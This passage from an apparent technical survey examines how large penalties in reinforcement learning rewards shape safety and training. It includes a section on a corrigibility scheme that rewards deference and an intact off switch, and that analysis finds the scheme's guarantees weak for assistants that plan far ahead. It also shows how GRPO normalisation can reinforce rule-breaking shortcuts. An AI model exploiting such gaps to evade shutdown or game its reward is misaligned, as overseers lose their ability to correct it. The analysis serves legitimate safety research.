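Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, though they did not test it. The designer picks an acceptable risk $p$. An action counts as safe if the best behaviour after it leads to a violation with probability below $p$. Every other action must lead to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does next. A finite cost can then separate the two groups only if

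$$q\gamma^{H} > p.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 10$ and $p = 1\%$, the required cost per step is about 1.2 if risky actions fail at least half the time. It is 121 if they fail at least 2% of the time, and at 1.1% no finite cost satisfies the condition. In other words, the extension needs a clear separation between safe and risky actions. (The appendix adds that $q$ can never exceed $p$, which would rule out a finite cost altogether. That seems too strong, because $q$ can exceed $p$ when every risky action is much riskier than the cut-off.)

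Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, set a different target, which is to make the violation as unlikely as the environment allows. This also covers environments in which no policy is perfectly safe. They consider tasks without discounting that end at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they compare only deterministic policies that are certain to end. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step, the reward for entering an unsafe state should lie below

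$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\},$$

which they call the Minmax penalty. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any of these policies. The controllability $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference, over all starting states, in the probability of ending safely, and $K$ is the smallest such difference among all the pairs. A deterministic task has $K = 1$. When the agent's choices make no difference to safety, $K$ is 0 and the formula no longer applies.

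The paper illustrates the formula with a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away in the other direction. If the agent's moves always succeed, heading for the goal gives a total reward of −2, so failing on purpose gives a higher reward until the penalty exceeds 2. The formula gives the same number, with $D = 2$ and $K = 1$. If each move instead goes wrong 40% of the time, the agent ends safely 60% of the time when it heads for the goal and 40% when it heads the other way. $K$ then falls to 0.2, and the formula gives a penalty of 10.

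Solving the example directly gives a lower threshold, about 2.7, which contradicts part of the theorem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but a penalty of 5 is enough in this example. For the satellite with the simple reward, any positive penalty was also enough. The formula is better read as giving a penalty large enough for every task reward within the stated range, which may be more than a particular task needs.

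An agent rarely has access to $D$ or $K$, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the critic has predicted so far. In a grid with a lava square, where a quarter of moves were random, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training, while the learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. The learned penalty also grew when the researchers made the moves more random.

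They then trained a simulated robot to reach goals among obstacles, in a modified task where any collision ended the episode. They compared their method with the standard algorithm it was built on, which received a reward of −1 for a collision, and with two constrained methods that had a cost limit of zero. Over 10 runs, robots trained with the learned penalty crashed much less often than the others but earned less reward for moving towards the goal. The results apply only to violations that end the episode, and the method treats all of them as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a baby.

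### Several ranks of rules in one reward

Each rule must outweigh all lower-ranked rules combined, so how fast the weights must grow depends on the largest total those rules can reach.

The driving reward of Veer and colleagues needs little more than a doubling at each rank, because a trajectory either keeps a rule or breaks it. For $N$ rules in order of priority, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right), \qquad a > 2.$$

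$\rho_i$ is positive when the trajectory satisfies rule $i$ comfortably and negative when it breaks the rule, and the step function turns these values into 1 or 0. The proof compares two trajectories at the first rule that only one of them satisfies. The bonus for that rule exceeds the sum of all lower bonuses by more than $a$. The average of the $\rho_i$ can differ by at most $a$ between the two trajectories, so it cannot reverse the ranking.

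With six rules and $a = 2.01$, the top bonus is 65.9 and the other five add up to 63.3. The ranking is exact, but after allowing for the comfort term, the gap between keeping and breaking the top rule is about 0.98, less than 1% of the reward's full range.

Veer and colleagues used one six-rule reward, without retuning it, in several simulations where a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. When the car was moving too fast to stop and the next lane had a space, it crossed the dashed line. When another vehicle filled that space, the car used the shoulder, which broke the higher-ranked rule against crossing a solid line. When the car was moving slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. The method plans one trajectory at a time and assumes the car knows how the other vehicles will move, so these results show that the reward's weights can express a hierarchy of rules,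 but not that an agent can learn from them.

In reinforcement learning, penalties at the lower ranks can add up over many steps. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) therefore sets the penalty at each rank by multiplying the one below it by the length of the longest detour an agent might need. If that is 50 steps and the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1, the penalty for a step through an undesirable region is 5. It is 250 for a step through a region that the agent must avoid as a priority, or for ending in the wrong place, and 12,500 for the worst way to end an episode. The agent then prefers any necessary detour to a single step at the next rank. Leahy and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments, and note that the precision of computer arithmetic eventually limits the number of ranks. In their experiments,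 the penalties also made training less likely to converge, so they added them only after the agent had learned to reach its goals.

### Tiers of states

Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, set the growth factor from the discount factor instead. Their simplest case has obstacles, goals and ordinary background states, and an episode is over once the agent reaches an obstacle or a goal. The rewards must satisfy

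$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the return from wandering among background states forever. Every route to a goal then scores higher than wandering forever, and every route into an obstacle scores lower. This is almost a penalty-dominated reward, but hitting an obstacle very late scores nearly the same as wandering forever. The gap therefore shrinks to zero when episodes have no time limit.

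Putting the rewards for the goal, background states and obstacles in the right order is not enough. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, with 1 for the goal, 0.5 for a background state and 0 for an obstacle. Wandering forever is worth 5, so the agent has no reason to finish. With −1 for a background state and −2 for an obstacle, wandering forever is worth −10, and an agent far from the goal may do better by entering an obstacle to end the episode.

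Zhou and colleagues measured how common such failures are on a small textbook grid with one goal and one lava square. They drew 1,000 rewards at random, all in the right order, and found that 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another policy is, at every point in time, at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better on either measure at some point. The percentage depends on the grid and on how the researchers drew the rewards, but it shows that the spacing of the rewards matters as well as their order.

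They prove that the tiered rule leads to an undominated policy in every environment of this kind. This guarantee is weaker than strict priority for safety. If one policy is more likely to reach the goal and another is more likely to avoid the lava, neither dominates, and the rule allows either. A designer who ranks safety first would still have to make the obstacle penalty large enough for the risks in the particular environment.

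With more than three tiers, each reward must be lower than the one above it divided by $1-\gamma$, and none may be positive. At $\gamma = 0.95$, every tier is therefore more than 20 times worse than the next. Starting from 0 and subtracting an extra 0.1 each time, as the experiments did, gives these values for six tiers:

| Tier | Reward | Rescaled to between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
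| 5 | −0.1 | −0.000006 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −0.00012 |
| 3 | −42.1 | −0.0025 |
| 2 | −842.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −16,842.1 | −1 |

In the first experiment, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, with one tier for each number of flags collected and one for the goal. The agent learned faster with the tiered reward than with a penalty of 1 per step or with a reward that added the tiers to that penalty as hints. The second comparison is more informative because both rewards contained the same knowledge of the task. Tiered rewards also did better in three navigation tasks with image inputs, although in one of them, FourRooms, the reward with added hints did better early in training and results varied widely between runs.

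Adding tiers generally sped up learning in simple grids. Part of the benefit probably comes from the extra information in the tiers, which the researchers based on distance to the goal. With images and a neural network, more tiers helped in an empty room, and seven or nine worked better than three or five in a task with a locked door. In FourRooms, five tiers worked best, and every further increase made performance worse.

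Zhou and colleagues blame the rescaling. They compressed all rewards into the range from −1 to 0 to keep training stable, and they say this pushed the upper tiers so close to zero that the network could no longer distinguish them. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with nine tiers, the best tier below the goal is at about −0.00000000000001. The explanation fits their experiment less well, because they lowered $\gamma$ to 0.5 for it to reduce this problem. At that setting the same tier is at about −0.004, which a computer can represent easily, though training noise might still hide it.

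### Weight gaps for a corrigible assistant

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the same idea to corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown by people. The proposal scores an assistant with five separate utility functions, or heads. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The total is a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ that must also satisfy three gaps:

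$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the task utility, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the impact penalty for an irreversible action. In the basic setting, the assistant chooses once between acting immediately, waiting for a person's approval, and switching itself off. Waiting earns +1 on the deference head, and either alternative earns −1.

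With $B = 1$, $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$ and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, acting without approval loses 20 points for deference and gains at most 19: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for lower impact and 2 for the task. Waiting therefore always scores higher, by at least 1 point. The other two gaps work the same way, with margins of 5 and 0.5. These weights are modest because there is only one decision and every head is bounded. It also helps that deference depends on the assistant's own move, so the penalty is never discounted by a small probability of violation.

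The margins must also be large relative to errors in the learned utilities and in planning. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure is at most $\varepsilon\,(1/\Delta_1 + 1/\Delta_2 + 1/\Delta_3)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the combined error and the $\Delta$ terms are the three margins. For the weights above, the sum in brackets is 3.2, so with a combined error of 0.01 the probability of a failure is at most 3.2%. Multiplying all the weights by 10 lowers this bound only if the combined error grows by less than a factor of 10.

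For an assistant that makes a series of decisions, the theorem requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the highest total score in a single round. In the example, $B_{\max}$ is 29, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ each margin would have to exceed 5,742. Larger weights don't help, because they also raise $B_{\max}$. The third margin is at most $\alpha_4$, which is always less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. At that discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of its value. An assistant that plans further ahead might still behave well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

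Nayebi acknowledges that the weights need further work and suggests widening the gaps automatically as $\gamma$ approaches 1, though this would not satisfy the theorem's condition. The other stated limits concern the heads. Current measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and extending them to agents that use tools for hours would require richer data. Measuring impact is also unsolved for robots and code-writing programs, which have an enormous range of possible actions. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever violate the rules, though checking it over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

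## What does the jump do to policy-gradient training?

A large enough penalty makes the best policy compliant, but training still has to find that policy. Policy-gradient methods follow the slope of expected return, and they can do this even when the reward has a jump because they never differentiate the reward itself. The difficulties come from how steep the slope is and how noisy the estimates of it are.

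### A smooth average of a jumping reward

Expected return is a sum over possible episodes $\tau$, each weighted by its probability under the policy:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

The returns $G(\tau)$ are fixed numbers, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the warehouse robot's violation probability through the sigmoid function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and a compliant shift earns $r$ on average. Then

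$$J = (1-p)\,r - pM = r - p\,(M+r), \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = -p(1-p)(M+r).$$

The gradient is smooth for every finite $M$. With $M = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, it is about −2.6 when half of all shifts end in a violation and −0.10 when 1% do.

The smoothness comes from randomness in the policy or the environment. If the robot steers at an exact distance from the walkway, its return drops from 0.5 to −10 at the edge and is flat on either side, so the gradient on either side is zero and doesn't indicate the drop. A random steering error spreads the drop out. The steepest slope is about 42 points per metre when the error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and about 420 when it is 1 cm. The drop therefore gets steeper during training if the policy becomes less random.

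Steep drops in return are common in standard benchmarks. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped expected return around trained policies in 27 simulated tasks, including Atari games and walking robots. When they moved the parameters along the estimated gradient, return often rose or stayed level for a short distance and then fell sharply. They chose 12 checkpoints (saved copies of a policy) with such a cliff in the gradient direction and 12 without one, and briefly trained each with two algorithms.

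A2C, which has no explicit limit on how far one update can change the policy, lost return at the cliffs under all eight combinations of settings, by 0.3% to 8.5%. Away from the cliffs, it gained return under seven of the eight combinations. PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update, changed return by at most 0.2% at the cliffs. But it also changed return by at most 0.4% elsewhere, so it may have avoided the cliffs partly by changing very little.

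Sullivan and colleagues used some very high learning rates to make sure that updates reached the cliffs, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training falls off one. The cliffs also didn't require a penalty for breaking a rule. Some of the most extreme occurred in pole-balancing tasks, where a small change in the policy can let the pole fall and end the episode.

### Curvature and the learning rate

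A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current parameters, and curvature measures how quickly that description goes out of date. In the robot example, the second derivative is

$$\frac{d^2J}{d\theta^2} = -p(1-p)(1-2p)(M+r),$$

which is never larger in size than about $0.096\,(M+r)$. With exact gradients, every update is guaranteed to improve the objective if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. That limit is about 2 at $M = 10$, 0.2 at $M = 100$ and 0.02 at $M = 1{,}000$. For large penalties it shrinks roughly as $1/M$.

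Exceeding the limit does no harm in this example, because every update lowers $\theta$ and a lower $\theta$ is always better. In a neural network, however, the same parameters also control the deliveries. Suppose $M = 100$, the violation probability is 20% and the learning rate is 1. One update moves $\theta$ from −1.4 to −17.5 and cuts the violation probability to about 1 in 40 million. A change that large would probably destroy any delivery skills that depend on the same parameters.

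Lowering the learning rate prevents this but also cancels the benefit of the larger penalty, because the update to $\theta$ depends on the learning rate multiplied by $M+r$. If a designer raises $M$ and lowers the learning rate in proportion, the violation probability falls at the same rate as before, but the robot learns to deliver parcels proportionally more slowly. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, can compensate for the overall scale of the reward, but they can't restore the balance between task and penalty when both act on the same parameter.

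Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove a related limit for language models that receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $J$ be the success rate on a question, $g^+$ the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers, and $g^-$ the same average over wrong answers. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = J(1-J)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

This has the same form as the robot's gradient, with a jump of 1 in place of $M+r$. The paper's limit applies to the distance the parameters move in each update. If that distance is small enough relative to the component of $g^+ - g^-$ along the update, and the updates keep making progress, the success rate converges to 100%. The paper also includes a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction but is too large, so the success rate falls at every step until it reaches zero.

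The collapse comes from the second-order effect of an update. An update in a helpful direction makes wrong answers less likely on average, but wrong answers are usually more varied than correct ones, and some of them become more likely. This side effect grows with the square of the update's size, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it, so a large enough update does more harm than good.

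The limit also becomes stricter for longer answers and for models that already succeed almost every time. Near 100% success, the permitted distance shrinks in proportion to $1-J$, but GRPO's updates shrink only in proportion to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. Relative to the limit, GRPO's updates are about ten times larger at 99% success than at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training sometimes stalls before reaching 100%. This range matters most when success means obeying a rule, because a designer will rarely accept a 1% violation rate.

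Their result also applies to a reward with two levels, $r$ for compliance and $-M$ for a violation. Without normalisation, the jump multiplies the gradient by $M+r$, so the learning rate has to fall by the same factor. The experiments test only part of the theory. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, accuracy rose with accumulated progress along $g^+ - g^-$, much as predicted. However, the collapse was shown only on the constructed problem, and none of the rewards included a penalty.

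### A sweep of penalty coefficients

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) varied the size of a penalty in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Their agent tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, measured by entropy, while keeping an expected cost within a limit. If the cost exceeds the limit by $x$, the penalty is $\beta x^2$. They prove that an upper bound on the objective's curvature grows linearly with $\beta$, and they set the learning rate to the inverse of that bound. The number of updates their theory requires therefore also grows about linearly once $\beta$ is large.

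In a small grid with dangerous holes, they estimated from saved checkpoints how many rounds of training the agent needed:

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Training rounds to convergence |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

A 20,000-fold increase in the coefficient $\beta$ made training only about 4.5 times longer. Once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further mainly slowed convergence and left the final entropy and cost almost unchanged. In a harder task, swinging up a pole on a cart that must stay within bounds, the average final entropy stayed between 787 and 826 as $\beta$ rose from 10 to 200. These differences mean little because the standard deviations were above 200.

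This is encouraging for designers who overestimate a penalty, but the penalty in the sweep differs from a jump. Its gradient is proportional to the current excess cost, so it fades to zero as the agent comes within the limit, however large $\beta$ is. A jump subtracts a fixed $M$ from the return of every violating episode, however small the excess. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about the noise that a jump adds.

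### Noise from rare violations

Training estimates the gradient from a sample of episodes, and a rare, large penalty makes that sample unreliable. If a violation costs $M$ and happens with probability $p$, it adds a standard deviation of

$$M\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

to the return. At $M = 100$ and $p = 1\%$, this is about 10. The task reward lies between 0 and 1, so its own standard deviation is at most 0.5. The number of episodes needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a plain average of returns needs about 400 times as many. For a standard error of 0.05, that means roughly 40,000 episodes instead of 100.

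The same noise affects parameters that have nothing to do with the walkway. Suppose one parameter only affects how the robot stacks parcels. After a chance violation, every action's advantage is about −99.5, so the robot's stacking choices on that shift become much less likely, even if they were good. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but slowly. Subtracting the average return as a baseline removes very little of the noise, because the average doesn't predict which episodes will have a violation. A critic that can predict a violation removes more, although its predictions may be least reliable near the boundary.

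Raising $M$ also doesn't make rare violations easier to learn from. At $p = 1\%$, the standard deviation of a single-episode estimate of the gradient for $\theta$ is about ten times the gradient, and both scale with $M$ when the penalty is large. A batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no violations, in which case it provides no direct evidence of how bad a violation is, whatever the value of $M$.

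### What happens inside a GRPO group

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which might seem to solve the problem of scale. It does keep the penalty from producing enormous updates, but it does so at the expense of the task. Take a group of eight answers in which four succeed and score 1, three fail without breaking any rule and score 0, and one breaks a rule. The advantages depend on the violation's score as follows:

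| Violation's score | Success | Compliant failure | Violation | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| −100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

With four successes and four compliant failures, the advantages would be +1 and −1, a difference of 2. Replacing one failure with a violation at a penalty of 10 reduces that difference to 0.28 and gives the other failures a positive advantage, so the update reinforces them too. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the violation's advantage but removes most of the remaining difference between success and failure.

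*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that in any group of $G$ answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. As one score becomes more extreme, its advantage approaches that limit. The other advantages all approach $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ with the opposite sign, so the differences among them shrink toward zero.

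The loss of task signal is worst for a policy that still breaks the rule often, because more of its groups contain a violation. If 1% of answers break the rule, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a violation, and the other 92.3% provide the normal task signal. If 20% of answers break it, 83% of groups contain a violation.

When violations are rare, the cap creates a different problem by making the size of the penalty nearly irrelevant. Suppose 1% of answers violate and half of the compliant answers succeed. Across the groups an answer might land in, the average advantage is about 0.9 for a success, −0.85 for a compliant failure and −2.6 for a violation. Turning about 1.5 failures into successes is then enough to offset replacing a typical compliant answer with a violation, whether $M$ is 10 or 100. Under the reward itself, it would take 10.5 or 100.5. A shortcut that produced two extra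 successes for every violation would greatly lower the total reward, but GRPO would reinforce it while violations stayed this rare. This calculation leaves out GRPO's clipping of large policy changes. Larger groups raise the cap and weaken the effect.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With a violation at −10, the advantages become 1.75 for a success, 0.75 for a failure and −9.25 for the violation. The difference between success and failure stays at 1 and the penalty keeps its full weight, but the noise remains, as does the need for a lower learning rate.

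The choice also changes how the objective weights different questions. For rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $s$, whereas GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$. GRPO's objective therefore weights a small improvement in $s$ by $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time.

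A large penalty changes these weights again. At $M = 100$, the standard deviation is about 10 on a question where the model violates the rule 1% of the time, compared with at most 0.5 on a question where it never does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the same improvement in the task counts for at most about a twentieth as much on the first question as on the second. With large groups, GRPO therefore learns the task most slowly on questions where the model sometimes violates the rule.

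A more robust baseline doesn't fix this by itself. Li and colleagues show that if the median, say, replaces the mean, either the extreme answer's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other answers still vanish. Their remedy first passes each score's distance $u$ from a robust reference through

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which leaves small distances almost unchanged and never exceeds $\kappa$. It then divides by the typical size of the transformed distances. For the group with a violation at −10, using the median as a simple reference and $\kappa = 1$, the advantages are 0.82 for a success, −0.82 for a compliant failure and −1.82 for the violation.

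That restores most of the task signal. But Li and colleagues designed the method for corrupted scores, where the extreme value is an error that training should mostly ignore. A penalty of 10 is deliberate, and bounding it weakens it further. Normalising the task and penalty scores separately before combining them avoids using one scale for both.

### Jumps in the reward and jumps in the best policy

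The choice of reward can also cause sudden changes in behaviour, even if training is perfect. For example, the robot's best plan switches from the walkway shortcut to the longer route when the penalty passes 0.5, although raising the penalty from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the best achievable return only from 0.51 to 0.50.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this pattern is general. Changing each reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each optimal action value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But the optimal policy can change abruptly, because when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only optimal choice.

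A jump in the reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Xu points out that a language model has finitely many possible texts and tokens, and any reward on a finite set is mathematically continuous. Rewards of 0 and 1 cause trouble because every route to a correct answer scores the same, which creates ties. The robot's violations are similarly tied, since they all score $-M$. But a large gap between compliance and violation moves the choice between them away from a tie. With a penalty of 10, an error of 1 in the penalty doesn't change the robot's best plan, whereas with a penalty of 0.51, an error of 0.02 can reverse it.

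Xu also reports a controlled experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Three reward models scored its answers for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing the safety reward model and removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data each led to large shifts on several safety and values benchmarks. These results fit the theory, but comparing individual models can't separate a jump in the optimal policy from ordinary variation between training runs. Xu acknowledges that training noise can itself cause such variation.

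Adding a bonus for randomness removes the jump. With a weight $\alpha$ on the policy's entropy, the optimal policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value including future bonuses. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

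If the robot chooses its plan once per shift and $\alpha = 0.1$, raising the penalty from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the probability of the shortcut from 52.5% to 47.5%, instead of from 100% to 0%. The drawback is that the robot never gives up the shortcut entirely, although a larger penalty makes it much less likely. Its probability is 0.7% at a penalty of 1 and about 3 in 10 million at a penalty of 2.

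## What does the jump do to learned value functions?

Most policy-gradient methods also train a critic, which has to represent the jump in the reward. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump as a steep slope. The resulting errors grow with the size of the jump.

### Fitting a slope to a jump

Training usually fits a critic $V$ by minimising the average squared error $(V(s)-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target for state $s$. If the network can't distinguish certain states, its best prediction for all of them is the average of their targets. That average is correct when chance decides which of them end in a violation, but wrong when the states really differ, like two positions on opposite sides of the walkway's edge.

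Suppose $M = 100$ and the warehouse robot's position at a narrow passage settles the outcome of the shift. Outside the walkway it earns 0.5, and inside it scores −100. Suppose also that the critic's prediction changes steadily over 10 cm, centred on the edge:

| Position | True value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm outside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 cm outside | 0.5 | −9.55 |
| 1 cm outside | 0.5 | −39.7 |
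| 1 cm inside | −100 | −59.8 |
| 4 cm inside | −100 | −89.95 |

At 4 cm outside, the robot is safe, but the prediction is far below the 0 the robot would get for standing at its charger. At 1 cm inside, the prediction is 40 points too high. With $M = 10$, the error at 4 cm outside would be about 1 instead of 10. More data from near the edge would let the network learn a steeper slope, but the policy goes there less often as it gets safer.

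Large penalties also dominate the loss. If the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and 1% of shifts end in a violation, each violation adds a squared error of about 10,100, while a compliant shift adds at most 0.25. Violations then account for 99.8% of the average loss, so training mostly fits the network to the penalty and does little to improve its estimates of which routes deliver more parcels.

Bootstrapping spreads the errors to earlier states. A bootstrapped target replaces the rest of the episode's return with the critic's own prediction for the next state $s'$:

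$$y = r + \gamma V(s').$$

An error at $s'$ therefore enters the target for $s$, then the target for the state before that. The robot's return is undiscounted, so an error of 10 points at the passage can reach the start of the shift in full. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would still be about 9 points ten steps earlier and 3.7 points a hundred steps earlier. Such errors make policy-gradient updates noisier if the method uses the critic only as a baseline for complete returns. If it also uses bootstrapped returns, the errors bias the updates.

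Underestimates also last longer than overestimates. If the critic's value for a safe position is too low, the policy avoids that position and never collects the data that would correct the error. An overestimate for a violating position leads the policy to go there and collect data that corrects it, though this causes more violations along the way.

Accurate information about a violation also takes time to spread back to earlier states. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) points out that a critic trained on rare violations gets a non-zero signal only at the moment of failure, which makes the values of earlier states hard to learn. The paper's method spreads the cost over the steps that made the violation more likely. Each episode's total cost stays the same, so the best policy does not change.

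### Jumps in cart-pole and robot-arm tasks

Values can jump even where rewards change smoothly. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) studied cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Their reward fell smoothly as the pole tilted or the cart left the centre, but the episode ended if either went too far. Each round of training estimated the Q-value of each action, the return that follows from taking it in a given state, and fitted a network to these estimates. The new policy then chose the action with the higher predicted Q-value.

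To isolate the fitting step, the researchers removed bootstrapping and computed the targets by simulating long episodes with the exact equations of motion. Even so, only 28 of the 100 rounds produced a policy that balanced the pole for 5,000 steps from all 1,000 starting states. Round 19 collapsed immediately after round 18 succeeded. When they fitted new networks to the same targets from 100 different random initialisations, the policies varied widely, and validation error didn't predict which ones would work.

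They then plotted the true Q-values at 10,000 pole angles and found large jumps between neighbouring angles, even though the simulation had no noise. The network averaged across these jumps, which can reverse the ranking of the two actions, and a few wrong pushes in a row are enough to drop the pole. Making 5% of the actions random reduced the jumps but didn't remove them.

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, give conditions that rule out such jumps. For a fixed policy, the value function is continuous if the reward is continuous and nearby trajectories separate no faster than exponentially. A penalty that jumps at the walkway's edge breaks the first condition. Cart-pole can break the second, because the policy switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, and falling cuts off all later reward. Harder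 and Peitz also prove that adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable.

In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer whose attention weights carry out bootstrapped updates. They measured its temporal-difference error, the difference between a prediction and its bootstrapped target, through an episode of a pick-and-place task from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The error was near zero in the first steps and later grew to around 10, with values of around 100. They attribute this to jumps in value under the benchmark's original rewards, and suggest rescaling the rewards.

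Dividing every reward by a constant wouldn't reduce the relative error, because the model's updates are linear in the rewards, so the values and their errors would shrink by the same factor. A more flexible network might do better, since this one can represent only the functions its fixed attention weights allow. Neither experiment involved a penalty for violations, but if the robot's critic were off by 10% at $M = 100$, the error would be ten times the range of parcel scores.

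### When the blur helps

An exact jump would be worse than a blurred one for algorithms that improve the policy by following the critic's slope. An early example is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy network, the actor, to choose actions that the critic rates higher. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, tested it on a task where any step to the left, however small, earns the reward. With random actions on 10% of steps, DDPG still failed in about 1% of 10,000 runs.

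In the failed runs, the actor had drifted to always moving right before it learned from any reward. The critic then settled close to the exact values for that policy, which are flat on either side of a jump. The flat critic gave the actor no gradient, so the actor stopped changing. Switching to data from the optimal policy after 20,000 steps didn't rescue the runs that were already stuck.

The actor drifted right in about half of all runs, so a 1% failure rate is surprisingly low. Matheron and colleagues attribute this to the critic's smoothing, which usually leaves a slope from the bad action towards the reward. Occasionally the critic overshoots near the jump and creates a dip that traps the actor. An actor stuck inside the walkway, where every position scores −100, would also depend on the critic's smoothing to find the way out. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a later algorithm with a randomised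 policy, solved the toy task quickly.

In *CACTO-BIC*, Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the critic's blurring of jumps in value. Their method combines reinforcement learning with a trajectory optimiser, which improves a proposed path until no small change makes it better. Starting points on either side of a boundary can lead the optimiser to different local solutions, so the value jumps there. The critic smooths the jump into a slope that guides the actor from the worse solution towards the better one.

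To find these boundaries, a second network predicts the standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of the critic's error $e$ by minimising

$$\ln \sigma(s) + \frac{e^2}{2\,\sigma(s)^2}.$$

The first term keeps $\sigma$ small, and the second raises it where the critic is often wrong. In each round after the first, the method draws ten times as many candidate starting points as it needs and keeps those with the highest $\sigma$. On three simulated systems that had to reach a target while avoiding heavily penalised obstacles, the method matched the earlier version using 30–40% as many optimised trajectories. The second network increased training time, which was one reason for moving the computation to graphics processors.

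Designers could use the same idea to focus a robot's practice near the edge of a forbidden area, ideally in simulation. It is less suitable where each visit to the edge risks a real violation.

### How rare violations drop out of the critic

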